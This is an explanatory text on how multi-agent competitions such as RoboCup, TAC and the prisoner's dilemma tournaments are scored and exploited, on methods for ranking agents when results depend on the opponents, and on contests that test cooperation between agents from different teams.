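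The trade-off is weaker evidence because luck can produce part of it. Some teams look strong under normal conditions because they were lucky in those games, and they will tend to do worse in the next set whatever the organisers change. Running many games under each condition would reduce this problem.

The 2001 evaluation tested whether teams could notice a change. The organisers halved the players' running speed on one side of the pitch without telling anyone. Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017) recall in *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* that human spectators could easily see the problem, but none of the simulated players could diagnose it. A player could in principle have compared the distance it expected to run with the distance it ran, and its team could then have attacked on the faster side. But no normal match had ever required this, so teams had little reason to program it.

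These evaluations did not decide the championship, which is probably why teams put more work into performance. In 2002, the league replaced the evaluation with a challenge that tested new simulator features, according to *Simulation League*, the league's summary of that year's event.

### Tuning to known opponents

CMUnited-99 won the 1999 simulation title, scoring 110 goals and conceding none. Its developers released the code, and the organisers entered the same program unchanged in 2000 to measure progress. It came fourth, scoring 25 goals and conceding seven. Several of the top teams that year, including the champion, FC Portugal, had built their own programs on the CMUnited-99 code. They had certainly improved on it, but they also knew exactly how it played, so the results don't separate general improvement from learning to beat this particular opponent.

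Before each match in the 2D league, the server normally sends each team its opponent's name, so a program can switch to a plan its designers prepared for that opponent. In *A Study on the Effect of Team Names on the Team Strategy*, Hatakeyama, Fukushima and colleagues (2021) collected the programs of 13 teams from the 2021 world championship and ran 1,000 round-robin tournaments with the names visible and another 1,000 with both teams' names hidden. The teams swapped sides halfway through each set.

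The table shows the five teams with the largest changes or the best official result, and their average points out of a possible 36:

| Team | Names visible | Names hidden | Change when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxsy | 21.7 | 18.7 | −3.0 |
| FRA-UNIted | 17.4 | 19.3 | +1.8 |
| Alice2021 | 24.4 | 25.5 | +1.1 |
| YuShan2021 | 27.8 | 26.8 | −1.0 |
| CYRUS (2021 champion) | 26.1 | 26.2 | +0.2 |

The other eight teams each changed by less than 0.4 points. With 1,000 tournaments in each set, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.23 points, so Oxsy's loss of three points is far too large to be due to chance.

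Results for individual pairings changed much more than the totals. When team names were visible, Oxsy's win rate rose by 21 percentage points against CYRUS, 23 against HfutEngine and 19 against ITAndroids. CYRUS's win rate fell by 28 points against Oxsy but rose by 32 against FRA-UNIted, so its total hardly changed. YuShan, Oxsy, HELIOS and Alice also did better against FRA-UNIted when they could identify it.

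Since Hatakeyama and colleagues hid both teams' names at once, they couldn't be sure which side of a pairing had changed its play. They think Oxsy had special plans for many opponents, because so many opponents are unlikely to have prepared plans that made them do worse against Oxsy. The match statistics support this, since Oxsy's passing, possession and other behavior changed more than its opponents' did. In FRA-UNIted's matches, the opponents' behavior changed more. Hiding the opponent's name from only one team at a time would show which side had changed.

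Hiding team names had little effect on the overall ranking. Oxsy and FRA-UNIted swapped fifth and sixth place, and every other team kept its position. The changes were larger in a short tournament with hidden names that the organisers had held at the 2021 event. FRA-UNIted came second, compared with eighth in the main competition, and HfutEngine fell from fourth to 11th. But HfutEngine was seventh in both large experiments, so most of its fall was probably due to luck or the tournament format.

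These findings are compatible with the earlier replays, in which Gabel and colleagues found no sign that 2D teams were learning only to beat the latest champions. A plan that a program uses only when it detects a certain opponent's name doesn't affect its other matches, so a team can have both good general play and special plans. But special plans make the ranking a less reliable measure of how well a team would do against unfamiliar opponents. Oxsy's official result, for example, partly reflects plans that would be useless against such opponents.

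### Tuning to the scoring rule

A scoring rule usually only approximates what the organisers want, so entrants can raise their score without doing any more of the real task. Anderson and colleagues give an example from RoboCup's 2005 rescue contest, where robots searched an imitation disaster site for victims. Detecting one victim with several kinds of sensor multiplied the score. Extra sensors are useful when a robot can't see someone, but a human operator who had already spotted a victim through the robot's camera could score more by detecting the same victim with its heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors.

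The best-known case comes from a 2004 rerun of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that opened each game with a prearranged sequence of moves so that they could recognise one another. After that, one program always cooperated and the other always defected, which gave the defector five points a move. When a program assigned to cooperate met an outsider, it kept defecting to hold down the outsider's score. The rules didn't forbid this coordination, and Southampton's programs took the top three places, while many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

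A small example shows how much such help is worth. Suppose 20 teams each enter tit for tat, and one more team enters a leader and five helpers. Each pair plays 200 moves with Axelrod's payoffs. The leader also plays tit for tat against outsiders, so it is no better at the game than they are. Ignoring the few moves needed for recognition, the scores are:

| | Against the other tit-for-tat programs | Against the leader | Against the five helpers | Total |
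|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary tit for tat | 19 × 600 | 600 | 5 × 199 | 12,995 |
| The leader | 20 × 600 | – | 5 × 1,000 | 17,000 |

Without the helpers, all 21 programs would tie on 12,000. A single helper would put the leader first, since it gives the leader 1,000 points and every other program 199.

This is collusion, meaning cooperation among some agents at the expense of others or of the contest's purpose. It also lowers social welfare. Two cooperating programs earn a combined 1,200 points in a game, while a leader and its helper earn only 1,000, and a helper and an outsider earn 403. The Southampton programs coordinated well, but the game was meant to test whether programs could cooperate with others that had their own interests. A helper had no interests of its own, because its designers cared only about their best result.

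The number of programs a team may enter is therefore part of the scoring rule. If a program's score is its total against the whole field and entries are unlimited, a team can raise its leader's score by adding helpers instead of improving the leader. Excluding games between teammates would not fully solve the problem. In the example, the leader would still average 600 points a game against outsiders, while an ordinary tit for tat program would average about 520 because the helpers had lowered its score. To solve the problem fully, the organisers would have to remove the helpers from everyone's results.

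Limiting each team to one program is simpler, but separate teams can still agree on a recognition signal beforehand. Organisers can prevent this more reliably by testing each entry only with agents they wrote themselves.

### Tuning to the public leaderboard

Even when nobody exploits the rules, the best score in a contest usually overstates how good its winner is. Suppose 100 equally good entries each play 100 matches, and each has an even chance of winning every match. An entry will win 50% on average, but the standard deviation of its win rate is

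√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 5 percentage points.

The best of 100 such results is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

50% + 2.5 × 5% ≈ 63%.

The top entry appears to be much better than the rest, but it was selected by luck and would be expected to win only 50% of a new set of matches. Playing more matches reduces this effect, and with 10,000 matches each, the top win rate would be only about 51%. A team can produce the same effect alone by submitting slightly different versions of one program and keeping whichever scored best.

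Short tournaments can also misrank teams. In the 2016 RoboCup 2D competition, Ri-one finished third after beating CSU_Yunlu 3–0 in one match. Prokopenko and colleagues later replayed each pairing of the top eight teams about 4,000 times, and the same two teams averaged 1.1 goals each. In the ranking based on these replays, Ri-one came sixth, and Oxsy rose from fifth to third. The top two kept their places, although the runner-up, HELIOS, scored slightly more goals than the champion, Gliders, in their games against each other.

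A hidden test can show whether a public leaderboard is misleading. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report a contest about maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. Entrants directed four specialised AI agents that handled jobs such as reading sensor data and preparing work orders. This was not a multi-agent competition in the sense used here, because a team's score didn't depend on other teams' entries. That independence also makes the leaderboard's effect easier to see.

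The contest had two tracks. Entrants could change how the system divided a task among the agents in the planning track, and how it carried out a fixed plan in the execution track. All entries ran on the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams tuned their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios involving kinds of equipment the teams had not worked with.

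The public and hidden execution scores had a rank correlation of −0.13, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team that led the public execution leaderboard fell from 72.73% to 45.45% on the hidden scenarios, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. In the planning track, where 20 teams had both scores, the correlation was 0.69.

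Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. The p-value of 0.71 means that a correlation at least this far from zero would be common if the scores were unrelated, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be moderately positive. With 13 teams, a correlation generally has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.5 would go undetected more than half the time.

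The scores were also very coarse. The percentages correspond to 8, 7 and 5 scenarios out of 11, so the leader's fall was three scenarios and the two rises were two scenarios each. If an entry has about a 55% chance of succeeding in each scenario, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points. Two scores for the same entry could easily differ by 20 points by chance, without any tuning. The low correlation may therefore come from narrow tuning, luck, or real differences between the two sets of tasks.

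The average scores are also inconclusive. The organisers chose each team's best public attempt, which probably owed something to luck, so the hidden scores should have been lower. The planning average fell by 11.3 points, but the execution average fell by only 1.4. The hidden scenarios may also have been easier or harder than the public ones.

There is better evidence that the public planning leaderboard could no longer separate good entries. An entry equivalent to the organisers' own template reached the top score of 72.73%, and so did an entry with a prompt twelve times as long. On the hidden scenarios, the longer prompt succeeded in just one more than the template. Teams kept making their entries more elaborate, but they could hardly tell from the leaderboard whether the changes helped.

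Despite having hidden tests, the organisers gave them only half as much weight as the public ones. Each track's score was

0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match,

where the last term was meant to measure how well the meaning of an answer matched the expected one. The public execution leader got about 57.3 points in that track, and each of the two teams that had risen got about 46.4. If the organisers had swapped the weights on the public and hidden scores, the leader would have had about 49.1 and the other two about 51.8.

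The semantic term barely affected the scores because it was mistakenly scaled from 0 to 1, while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. It added no more than 0.05 points to any team's score in a track. Either correcting the scale or giving the two tracks equal weight would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the track weights and the scale of the semantic term, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A team that tuned its entry to this formula would have been responding partly to an error.

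The organisers also limited each team to 50 attempts, which made it harder to try many versions and keep the luckiest. But the limit works only if the organisers know which accounts belong to the same team. More than half of the 149 registered teams listed several usernames, and four of the 11 teams in the final ranking used different accounts for the two tracks. The organisers had to match accounts to teams by hand, though Patel and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating. Contests that allow one program per team to prevent collusion have the same problem.

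### Do several events and changing rules help?

Anderson and colleagues argue that organisers can discourage narrow tuning by testing the same robot on many tasks and changing the rules over time. Their example is HuroCup, which is part of FIRA, an organisation that also holds robot football competitions. The organisers first planned a football contest for humanoid robots, but soon found that teams were developing walks and kicks suited to its flat hardwood floor.

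By 2009, HuroCup had eight events, including a sprint, basketball, weightlifting, wall climbing and an outdoor marathon. Because one robot had to do them all for a combined score, specialised equipment was less attractive. A powerful throwing motor might help in basketball, but its weight would make the robot slower and harder to balance in other events. Anderson and colleagues say teams have rarely tried such motors. In some events, a ball or climbing holds were also placed randomly for each attempt, so a robot couldn't just repeat memorised movements.

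Their best evidence for changing the rules comes from the obstacle run. In 2004, about half the teams used infrared distance sensors to detect the obstacles, which the organisers regarded as a specialised shortcut. The organisers responded by adding holes and gates that the sensors couldn't easily detect. Fewer teams then used the sensors, and few complained when the organisers finally banned them in 2009.

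This shows that a rule change can make one shortcut less useful. Nobody tested the robots on a task outside the contest or compared them with robots from a narrower contest, so we don't know whether they became better at unfamiliar tasks.

Holding several events may not be enough to prevent narrow tuning, because teams know the events in advance and can prepare for each separately. Adding up the scores also lets a robot rank highly despite doing very badly in some events. If each of eight events were worth 10 points, a robot that scored 10 in six and nothing in the other two would beat one that scored 7 in all eight, by 60 points to 56. Taking each robot's lowest score into account would reward breadth more, but a single breakdown could then ruin a good robot's result.

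Changing the rules has had mixed results in other competitions. The day-0 ordering race in TAC's supply-chain game continued after the organisers changed the prices and storage charges in 2004. If organisers announce new rules well in advance, entrants can tune their programs to those instead. The RoboCup evaluations of 1999 to 2001 made this harder by including some surprise changes. Even hidden tests don't guarantee that a general method will win. For example, a hand-coded entry won the Melting Pot contest, which was intended for learning agents.

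Frequent changes also make progress harder to measure. Even though Gabel and colleagues studied stable years, they had to consider whether halving the time allowed for corner kicks in 2011 had affected the older teams. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the main contest stable and adding a separate surprise test each year, but the RoboCup evaluations suggest that teams will put less effort into that test unless it counts towards the title.

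## How can agents be ranked when results depend on the opponents?

The method organisers choose for turning match results into a ranking can change the order of the agents, even if nobody tunes an entry to the contest.

### Average score and Elo

The simplest method is to average each entry's results against the whole field. The average weights every opponent equally, so a kind of opponent that appears five times has five times the influence of one that appears once. It is fair only if all entries face the same opponents, and informative only if those opponents appear in sensible proportions.

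The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, allows for players having faced different opponents. Each player has a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400)).

Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a match, the rating changes by

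K × (actual score − expected score),

where K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player who is 100 points ahead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat.

Elo assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a counterexample from the board game Go. It involves two versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, one using a network that evaluates positions and the other a network that suggests moves, and a rival program called Zen:

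| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Position version against move version | 70% | 41% |
| Move version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against position version | 60% | 42% |

The three programs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Elo gets the favorite wrong in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested an extended rating that gives each player extra numbers to describe cyclic strengths, and it got all three right.

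Elo can correct for an uneven schedule but not for a field that overrepresents some kinds of player. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings stop changing when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In a full round-robin, Elo therefore gives the same ranking as average win rate.

### The effect of a copy

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each has one win from two matches, so they tie. Then someone enters a copy of C, which draws with the original:

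| Entry | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | ½ | 1½ |
| Copy of C | 1 | 0 | ½ | – | 1½ |

B now leads the table, although no agent has changed. Its good result against C counts twice, and so does A's bad one.

Elo has the same problem. If the stronger side wins 99% of the time in each pairing, the ratings settle with B about 90 points above C and A about 90 points below C. The formula then gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although A wins 99% of their matches.

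Copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies of agents. They imagine two people who each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, to play for them. Each person's payoff is the log-odds of winning, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. This is zero for an even match. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither person can improve their payoff by changing only their own choice. There may be several equilibria, so the method uses the one that spreads probability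 most evenly across the agents. Each agent's score is its average log-odds of winning against that equilibrium mix.

For A, B and C, the mix is 1/3 each. Adding the copy changes it to

A: 1/3, B: 1/3, C: 1/6, copy of C: 1/6.

The two copies share the weight that C had alone. B now loses to an agent with weight 1/3 and beats the two copies, which have a combined weight of 1/3, so its score is zero. The others also score zero, so all the agents tie again.

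If one agent beats all the others, it gets the entire weight, and the method scores every agent by how well it does against that one. This can make the scores unstable. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a slight edge over A, there is a cycle and all three tie. If A has the slight edge, it gets all the weight, C scores almost as well as A, and B is scored on its 18% chance of beating A. A few lucky games between A and C could move B from joint first to a distant last.

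The same method can rank agents on a set of tasks by treating the tasks as opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs, although the programs had better unweighted average scores. Lanctot and colleagues object that the equilibrium selects the tasks adversarially, so the ranking may depend on only a few of them. They also found that the ranking can change greatly depending on which agents are included.

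### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that Nash averaging applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That excludes most contests about cooperation. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is more general: researchers treat the choice of which program to enter as a game and use simulations to estimate its payoffs.

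Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder always offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the possible combinations of strategies. There are ten here, since it doesn't matter which bidder uses which strategy.
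2. Simulate each combination many times, in this case 10,000.
3. Record the average payoffs in a table and look for an equilibrium.
4. Score each strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it while the others stay at the equilibrium.

This part of the payoff table shows what one bidder earns when the other two bid alike:

| The other two bid | Bidding 0.3 | Bidding 0.5 | Bidding 0.7 |
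|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Everyone bidding 0.3 is the only combination of fixed choices in which nobody gains by switching. A bidder who switches from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 7.3 points less, and one who switches to 0.7 scores 22.6 less, so the ranking is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7. However, 0.5 is the best choice against two bidders at 0.7.

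### A reordered trading tournament

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) applied this method to programs from the 2005 and 2006 supply-chain contests. With six programs to choose from and six places in each game, there are 462 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 56 by having each program fill places in pairs. They still ran 2,110 valid games for 2005 alone, which took about 15,000 processor-hours at more than seven per game.

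In the 2005 analysis, the equilibrium was a mix of five programs:

| Program | Share of the equilibrium mix | Tournament result |
|---|---|---|
| PhantAgent | 40% | Eliminated in the semi-finals, with an average loss of $6.6 million |
| Mertacor | 38% | Third in the final |
| TacTex | 11% | Won the final |
| MinneTAC | 6% | Fifth in the final |
| Deep Maize | 6% | Fourth in the final |
| GoBlueOval | 0% | Eliminated in the quarter-finals |

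The shares in an equilibrium mix do not rank the programs, because every program in the mix earns the same against it. The analysis shows that PhantAgent could compete with the finalists, but not that it was the best of them.

Jordan and colleagues then ranked eleven programs from both years by how well each did against an equilibrium mix of 2006 programs. The 2005 version of TacTex, the reigning champion when the 2006 contest began, came last. Switching from the mix to that version cost $6.0 million, compared with $1.5 million for PhantAgent's 2005 version and $0.6 million for Mertacor's.

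The conditions of the analysis may have contributed to TacTex's drop in the rankings. The tournament version learned from one game to the next, but the version in the simulations could not. The 2005 programs also played under slightly different rules. And because programs entered in pairs, each one competed with a copy of itself, which never happened in the tournament. Jordan and colleagues found that all the programs did poorly when many copies of themselves were playing. TacTex probably deserved its title under the tournament's conditions, but the simulations suggest that its advantage didn't carry over to other conditions.

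The analysis would also have helped the researchers' own team, which changed its agent, Deep Maize, between the 2006 semi-finals and final. In the simulations, the semi-final version tied for first, while using the new one cost $0.95 million, so the researchers concluded they had entered the wrong version in the final.

They also measured progress between the two years by introducing three of the top 2006 programs into an equilibrium mix of 2005 programs. Each earned between $4.2 million and $6.6 million more than the programs in the mix.

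### α-Rank

A game can have several equilibria, and finding one can take an impractical amount of computing. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by simulating a kind of evolution. In the simplest version, everyone in a population uses the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent, which either spreads through the population or dies out. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it over a very long run.

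*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the chance that a newcomer takes over:

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−αd)) ÷ (1 − e^(−αmd)),

where d is the newcomer's payoff advantage, m is the size of the population, and α determines how strongly payoffs affect survival. In a population of 50, a newcomer with αd = 0.1 takes over about 9.6% of the time. With αd = −0.1, its chance is only about 0.07%, and with no advantage either way it is 1 in 50, or 2%. Researchers usually raise α until the ranking stops changing.

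α-Rank can handle cycles, games with many players, and players with different roles. In the original A, B and C example, the population spends a third of its time on each agent. But α-Rank isn't immune to copies. With the copy of C included and a high α, the population spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the others. A population of A's can fall to either C or its copy, so it lasts half as long on average as a population of B's, which can fall only to A.

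### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat ranking as an election in which the agents are the candidates and each game or task is a voter. A game's vote is the order in which the agents finished. This method can combine games scored on different scales, but it ignores how large each win was.

They compare several voting rules, including these three:

- Copeland's rule ranks agents by how many opponents they beat in a majority of their head-to-head comparisons.
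- Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head results from the most to the least one-sided and accepts them in that order, skipping any result that would complete a cycle.
- Maximal lotteries finds a Nash equilibrium as Nash averaging does, but the payoffs are the margins of victory in votes. An iterated version removes the agents in the equilibrium mix, ranks them as a group, and repeats the process with the rest.

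In the Go example, ranked pairs first accepts that the move version beats Zen (100%), then that the position version beats the move version (70%). It skips Zen's 60% win rate against the position version because including it would complete a cycle. The position version therefore ranks first, the move version second and Zen third, even though Zen usually beats the position version. Maximal lotteries gives the position version 62.5% of the weight, Zen 25% and the move version 12.5%, and the iterated version ranks all three as one group. The group is the more accurate answer for an organiser who wants to know whether there is a clear winner.

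This table compares the methods. "Strong selection" means a high α:

| Method | An agent that beats every other always comes first | Immune to exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | No | No |
| Elo | No | No |
| Nash averaging | Yes | Yes |
| α-Rank | Yes, with strong selection | No |
| Copeland | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes |

Lanctot and colleagues favor maximal lotteries, partly because an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of games also wins when the organisers combine the sets. Copeland and ranked pairs lack this property.

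Calculating the rankings takes little computation compared with running the matches. Suppose there are ten entries and the organisers want 100 results for each comparison. A two-player game has 45 pairs, so these methods need about 4,500 matches, although Elo can work with fewer because not every pair has to meet. A six-player game in which several players may use the same program has 5,005 combinations, so a full payoff table for empirical game-theoretic analysis or α-Rank would take 500,500 matches.

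Voting rules need far fewer matches in this case. Each six-player match compares 15 pairs of entries, so about 300 well-arranged matches would give 100 comparisons per pair. But these comparisons average over the other players in each match, so they can't show whether A beats B only when C is also in the game.

### Ranking language-model agents

Copies are a practical problem in ranking language models, since many entries may be slight variations on the same model or prompt. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a method whose ratings don't change when copies are added, even in games with many players and partly shared interests, which Nash averaging can't handle. The paper describes language models as an important application because prompts often test overlapping skills.

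Organisers still use Elo because it is simple. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* to rank language-model agents in a contest, and found the same top three with Copeland, ranked pairs and iterated maximal lotteries. Running several methods on the same results takes almost no extra work, and a disagreement would have been a useful warning that the ranking depended on the method.

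A single ranking can also hide that different models are best at different things. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) introduces NashEval, which estimates a separate payoff table and equilibrium for each context. The researchers tested it on data that included RouterBench, a benchmark for deciding which language model should answer a given question. They knew the true payoffs only in their artificial examples, so on RouterBench they compared NashEval's results with approximate ones. RouterBench also compares models' answers to the same questions rather than their behavior towards one another, so it doesn't test how well the method would rank agents in a negotiation.

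### What a ranking method can't repair

No ranking method can make up for partners that are missing from the field. If a field contains only programs that never defect first, tit for tat and a program that always cooperates get identical results against everyone, so a method that is immune to copies would treat them as copies. They differ only when someone defects, so the organisers need to include a defector to tell them apart. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about Nash averaging in general, and recommend using it with a diverse set of agents and tasks.

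A ranking method also can't correct a payoff that leaves out harm to others. In the auction example, the bidders do best when they all bid low, but this reduces the seller's income, which isn't in the payoff table. A payoff can also leave out benefits to others. Wellman and colleagues found that Deep Maize's blocking tactic in 2003 raised profits for the whole field, but a ranking based on each agent's own profit gives Deep Maize no credit for its rivals' gains.

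A ranking can put a harmful strategy first even when its payoff table includes every agent. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, α-Rank and Copeland's rule would all rank a defector above a cooperator in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, although both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. These methods identify the strategies that succeed when each player cares only about its own payoff.

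Organisers who want to reward cooperation can add the other players' returns to an agent's payoff before ranking. They have to decide whose returns to count, and how heavily, before the matches begin, because they can't later count effects on customers or bystanders that the simulation didn't record.

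## How have contests tested cooperation between different teams' agents?

In an ordinary RoboCup match, the same people program every player on a side, so no player has to work with unfamiliar teammates. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, and its formal definition to a 2010 paper by Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein.

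### Two conventions that clash

Suppose a loose ball lies between two robots on the same side. Team A's rule is that the robot on the left takes the ball and the one on the right covers the goal. Team B's rule is the reverse. This is what happens in each combination:

| Robot on the left | Robot on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Team A | Left takes the ball, right covers |
| Team B | Team B | Right takes the ball, left covers |
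| Team A | Team B | Both go for the ball |
| Team B | Team A | Both cover, and nobody takes the ball |

Each rule works perfectly among robots that share it, so both teams would get full marks if each were tested alone. Agents that train by playing with copies of themselves can learn either rule, because both earn the full reward, and they may never encounter the other rule in training.

In an open contest, a robot's average score then depends on how common its rule is. If seven of ten teams use A's rule, a robot from one of those seven uses the same rule as six of its nine possible partners. A robot from one of the other three uses the same rule as only two, although its rule is just as good.

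A robot can do better by working out which rule its partner follows. One standard approach, which *The Collaboration Gap* describes, is to list the types of teammate it might meet and update the probability of each type as the teammate acts. Suppose a robot starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, and teammates follow their own rule 90% of the time. After it sees one action that fits A's rule, the probability that its partner uses that rule is

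(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%.

After a second such action, it is about 99%. But the robot has to watch for a while before this helps, and two robots that each wait for the other to act may both leave the ball where it is.

### Drop-in football

The 2010 paper suggested testing such agents at RoboCup, and in 2013 three RoboCup leagues tried it. In *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, Genter, Laue and Stone (2016) describe the version they helped run in the league where every team uses the same robot. Each team programmed one drop-in player, and the organisers mixed these into sides of five. Designers found out who their robot's teammates were half an hour to several hours before a match, and the organisers told them not to agree on anything in advance.

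The robots could send one another messages in a common format, giving their position, where they had seen the ball, and what role they intended to take. Some robots sent nothing and others sent wrong information, often because they had misjudged their own position. From 2015 a robot had to send at least 20 messages a minute or it couldn't play, but the organisers had no way to ensure the messages were accurate.

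The scoring combined match results with marks from human judges, and it changed every year:

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Match results | Average goal difference | Average goal difference | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss, −2 for not playing |
| How the two were combined | Judges' mark out of 10, plus goal difference scaled so that the best robot got 10 | Each scaled from 0 to 100, then added | Results scaled from 0 to 100 and judges' marks from 0 to 200, then added |

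Judging the robots by match results alone would have required far more games. Every robot on a side gets the same goal difference, and in the first two years this included robots that never left the sideline. In the 3D simulation league, where games are easy to run, organisers found that goal differences stabilised only after about half of the possible pairings of sides had played. Ten robots can be divided into two sides of five in 126 ways, so the same proportion would mean 63 games, whereas the physical robots played six to eight each.

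A robot's average over six games depends partly on luck. If the goal difference has a standard deviation of two goals from game to game, that average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 goals, a quarter of the 3.2 goals that separated the best robot from the worst in 2014.

The judges' job was to assess teamwork separately from skill. In 2014 they gave up to four points for a sensible pass and up to three for receiving one, took off two for pushing a teammate, and added or subtracted up to ten per half for general participation. They were told to ignore goals, which already counted elsewhere in the scoring. But the judges came from the competing teams, and some had hardly any time to learn the criteria. Genter and colleagues consider the scores only a rough measure of how good a teammate each robot was.

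They also argue that the judges measured something distinct from match results, since the two rankings correlated at only 0.36 in 2014 and 0.51 in 2015. This doesn't follow, because two noisy measurements of the same quality would also correlate weakly.

Combining the two scores also caused a problem. In 2014 one robot, UTH-CAR, missed most of its games and got an average judges' mark of −15.6, while the next lowest was −8.0. Because the scale ran from the lowest mark to the highest, UTH-CAR's mark pushed most of the other robots into the top third and made the judges' opinions count for less. If the organisers had left UTH-CAR out of the scale, rUNSWift, from the University of New South Wales, would have come fifth instead of ninth. In 2015 the organisers excluded robots with negative averages.

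### Did good teams make good teammates?

A team's rank in the main competition appeared to be only loosely related to its rank in the drop-in games. The correlation between the two was 0.73 in 2013, with six teams, then 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. Each of the later years had about 20 teams, so either figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

rUNSWift won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 and came ninth in the drop-in games both times. It would be easy to conclude that the champions were poor teammates, but the judges thought otherwise. They gave its robot the second-highest marks in 2014 and the fifth-highest in 2015. What held it back was the results of the sides it played on, which may have been bad luck with teammates. Some other low rankings had little to do with teamwork either. UChile came fourth in the main competition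 in 2014 and second to last in the drop-in games, partly because it failed to put a working robot on the pitch for some of them.

The designers' descriptions of their strategies are more informative than the rankings. In 2014 the most common plan was to go for the ball if it was close or no other robot was going for it, and otherwise to take a supporting position. Some robots that ignored messages stood at a fixed spot and waited for the ball to come near. Several teams avoided playing in goal because they thought a goalkeeper had little chance to earn points from the judges. More robots played in goal after the scoring changed in 2015.

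By 2015, seven of the 19 teams that described their use of messages ignored everything their teammates sent. Nine used the information, and three more used it only after checking that it was plausible. B-Human's robot, for example, compared a teammate's reports of the ball with its own sightings, and relied on that teammate only after several reports had matched. The top four robots all used their teammates' messages. The fifth, NTU RoboPAL, ignored them and just looked for the ball and kicked it.

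Both years ended with a game between the five best drop-in players and the champion of the main competition. In 2014 the drop-in side lost 4–2, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 it lost 5–0. Several of its robots went for the ball at once, and none consistently held a position away from it. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had been programmed to be wary of unreliable teammates and couldn't adjust to capable ones. If so, the drop-in games had selected agents that coped well with weak, unfamiliar teammates, a narrower skill than ad hoc teamwork.

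### Sharing a radio band

Unlike drop-in players on the same side, who want the same result, teams in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (2016 to 2019) had mixed motives. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest. Each team programmed a network of radios that had to share one band of frequencies with rival networks. If nearby radios transmit on the same frequency at the same time, they interfere with each other and data gets lost. DARPA (2016) promised $2 million to the winner and smaller prizes to the second- and third-best "collaborators".

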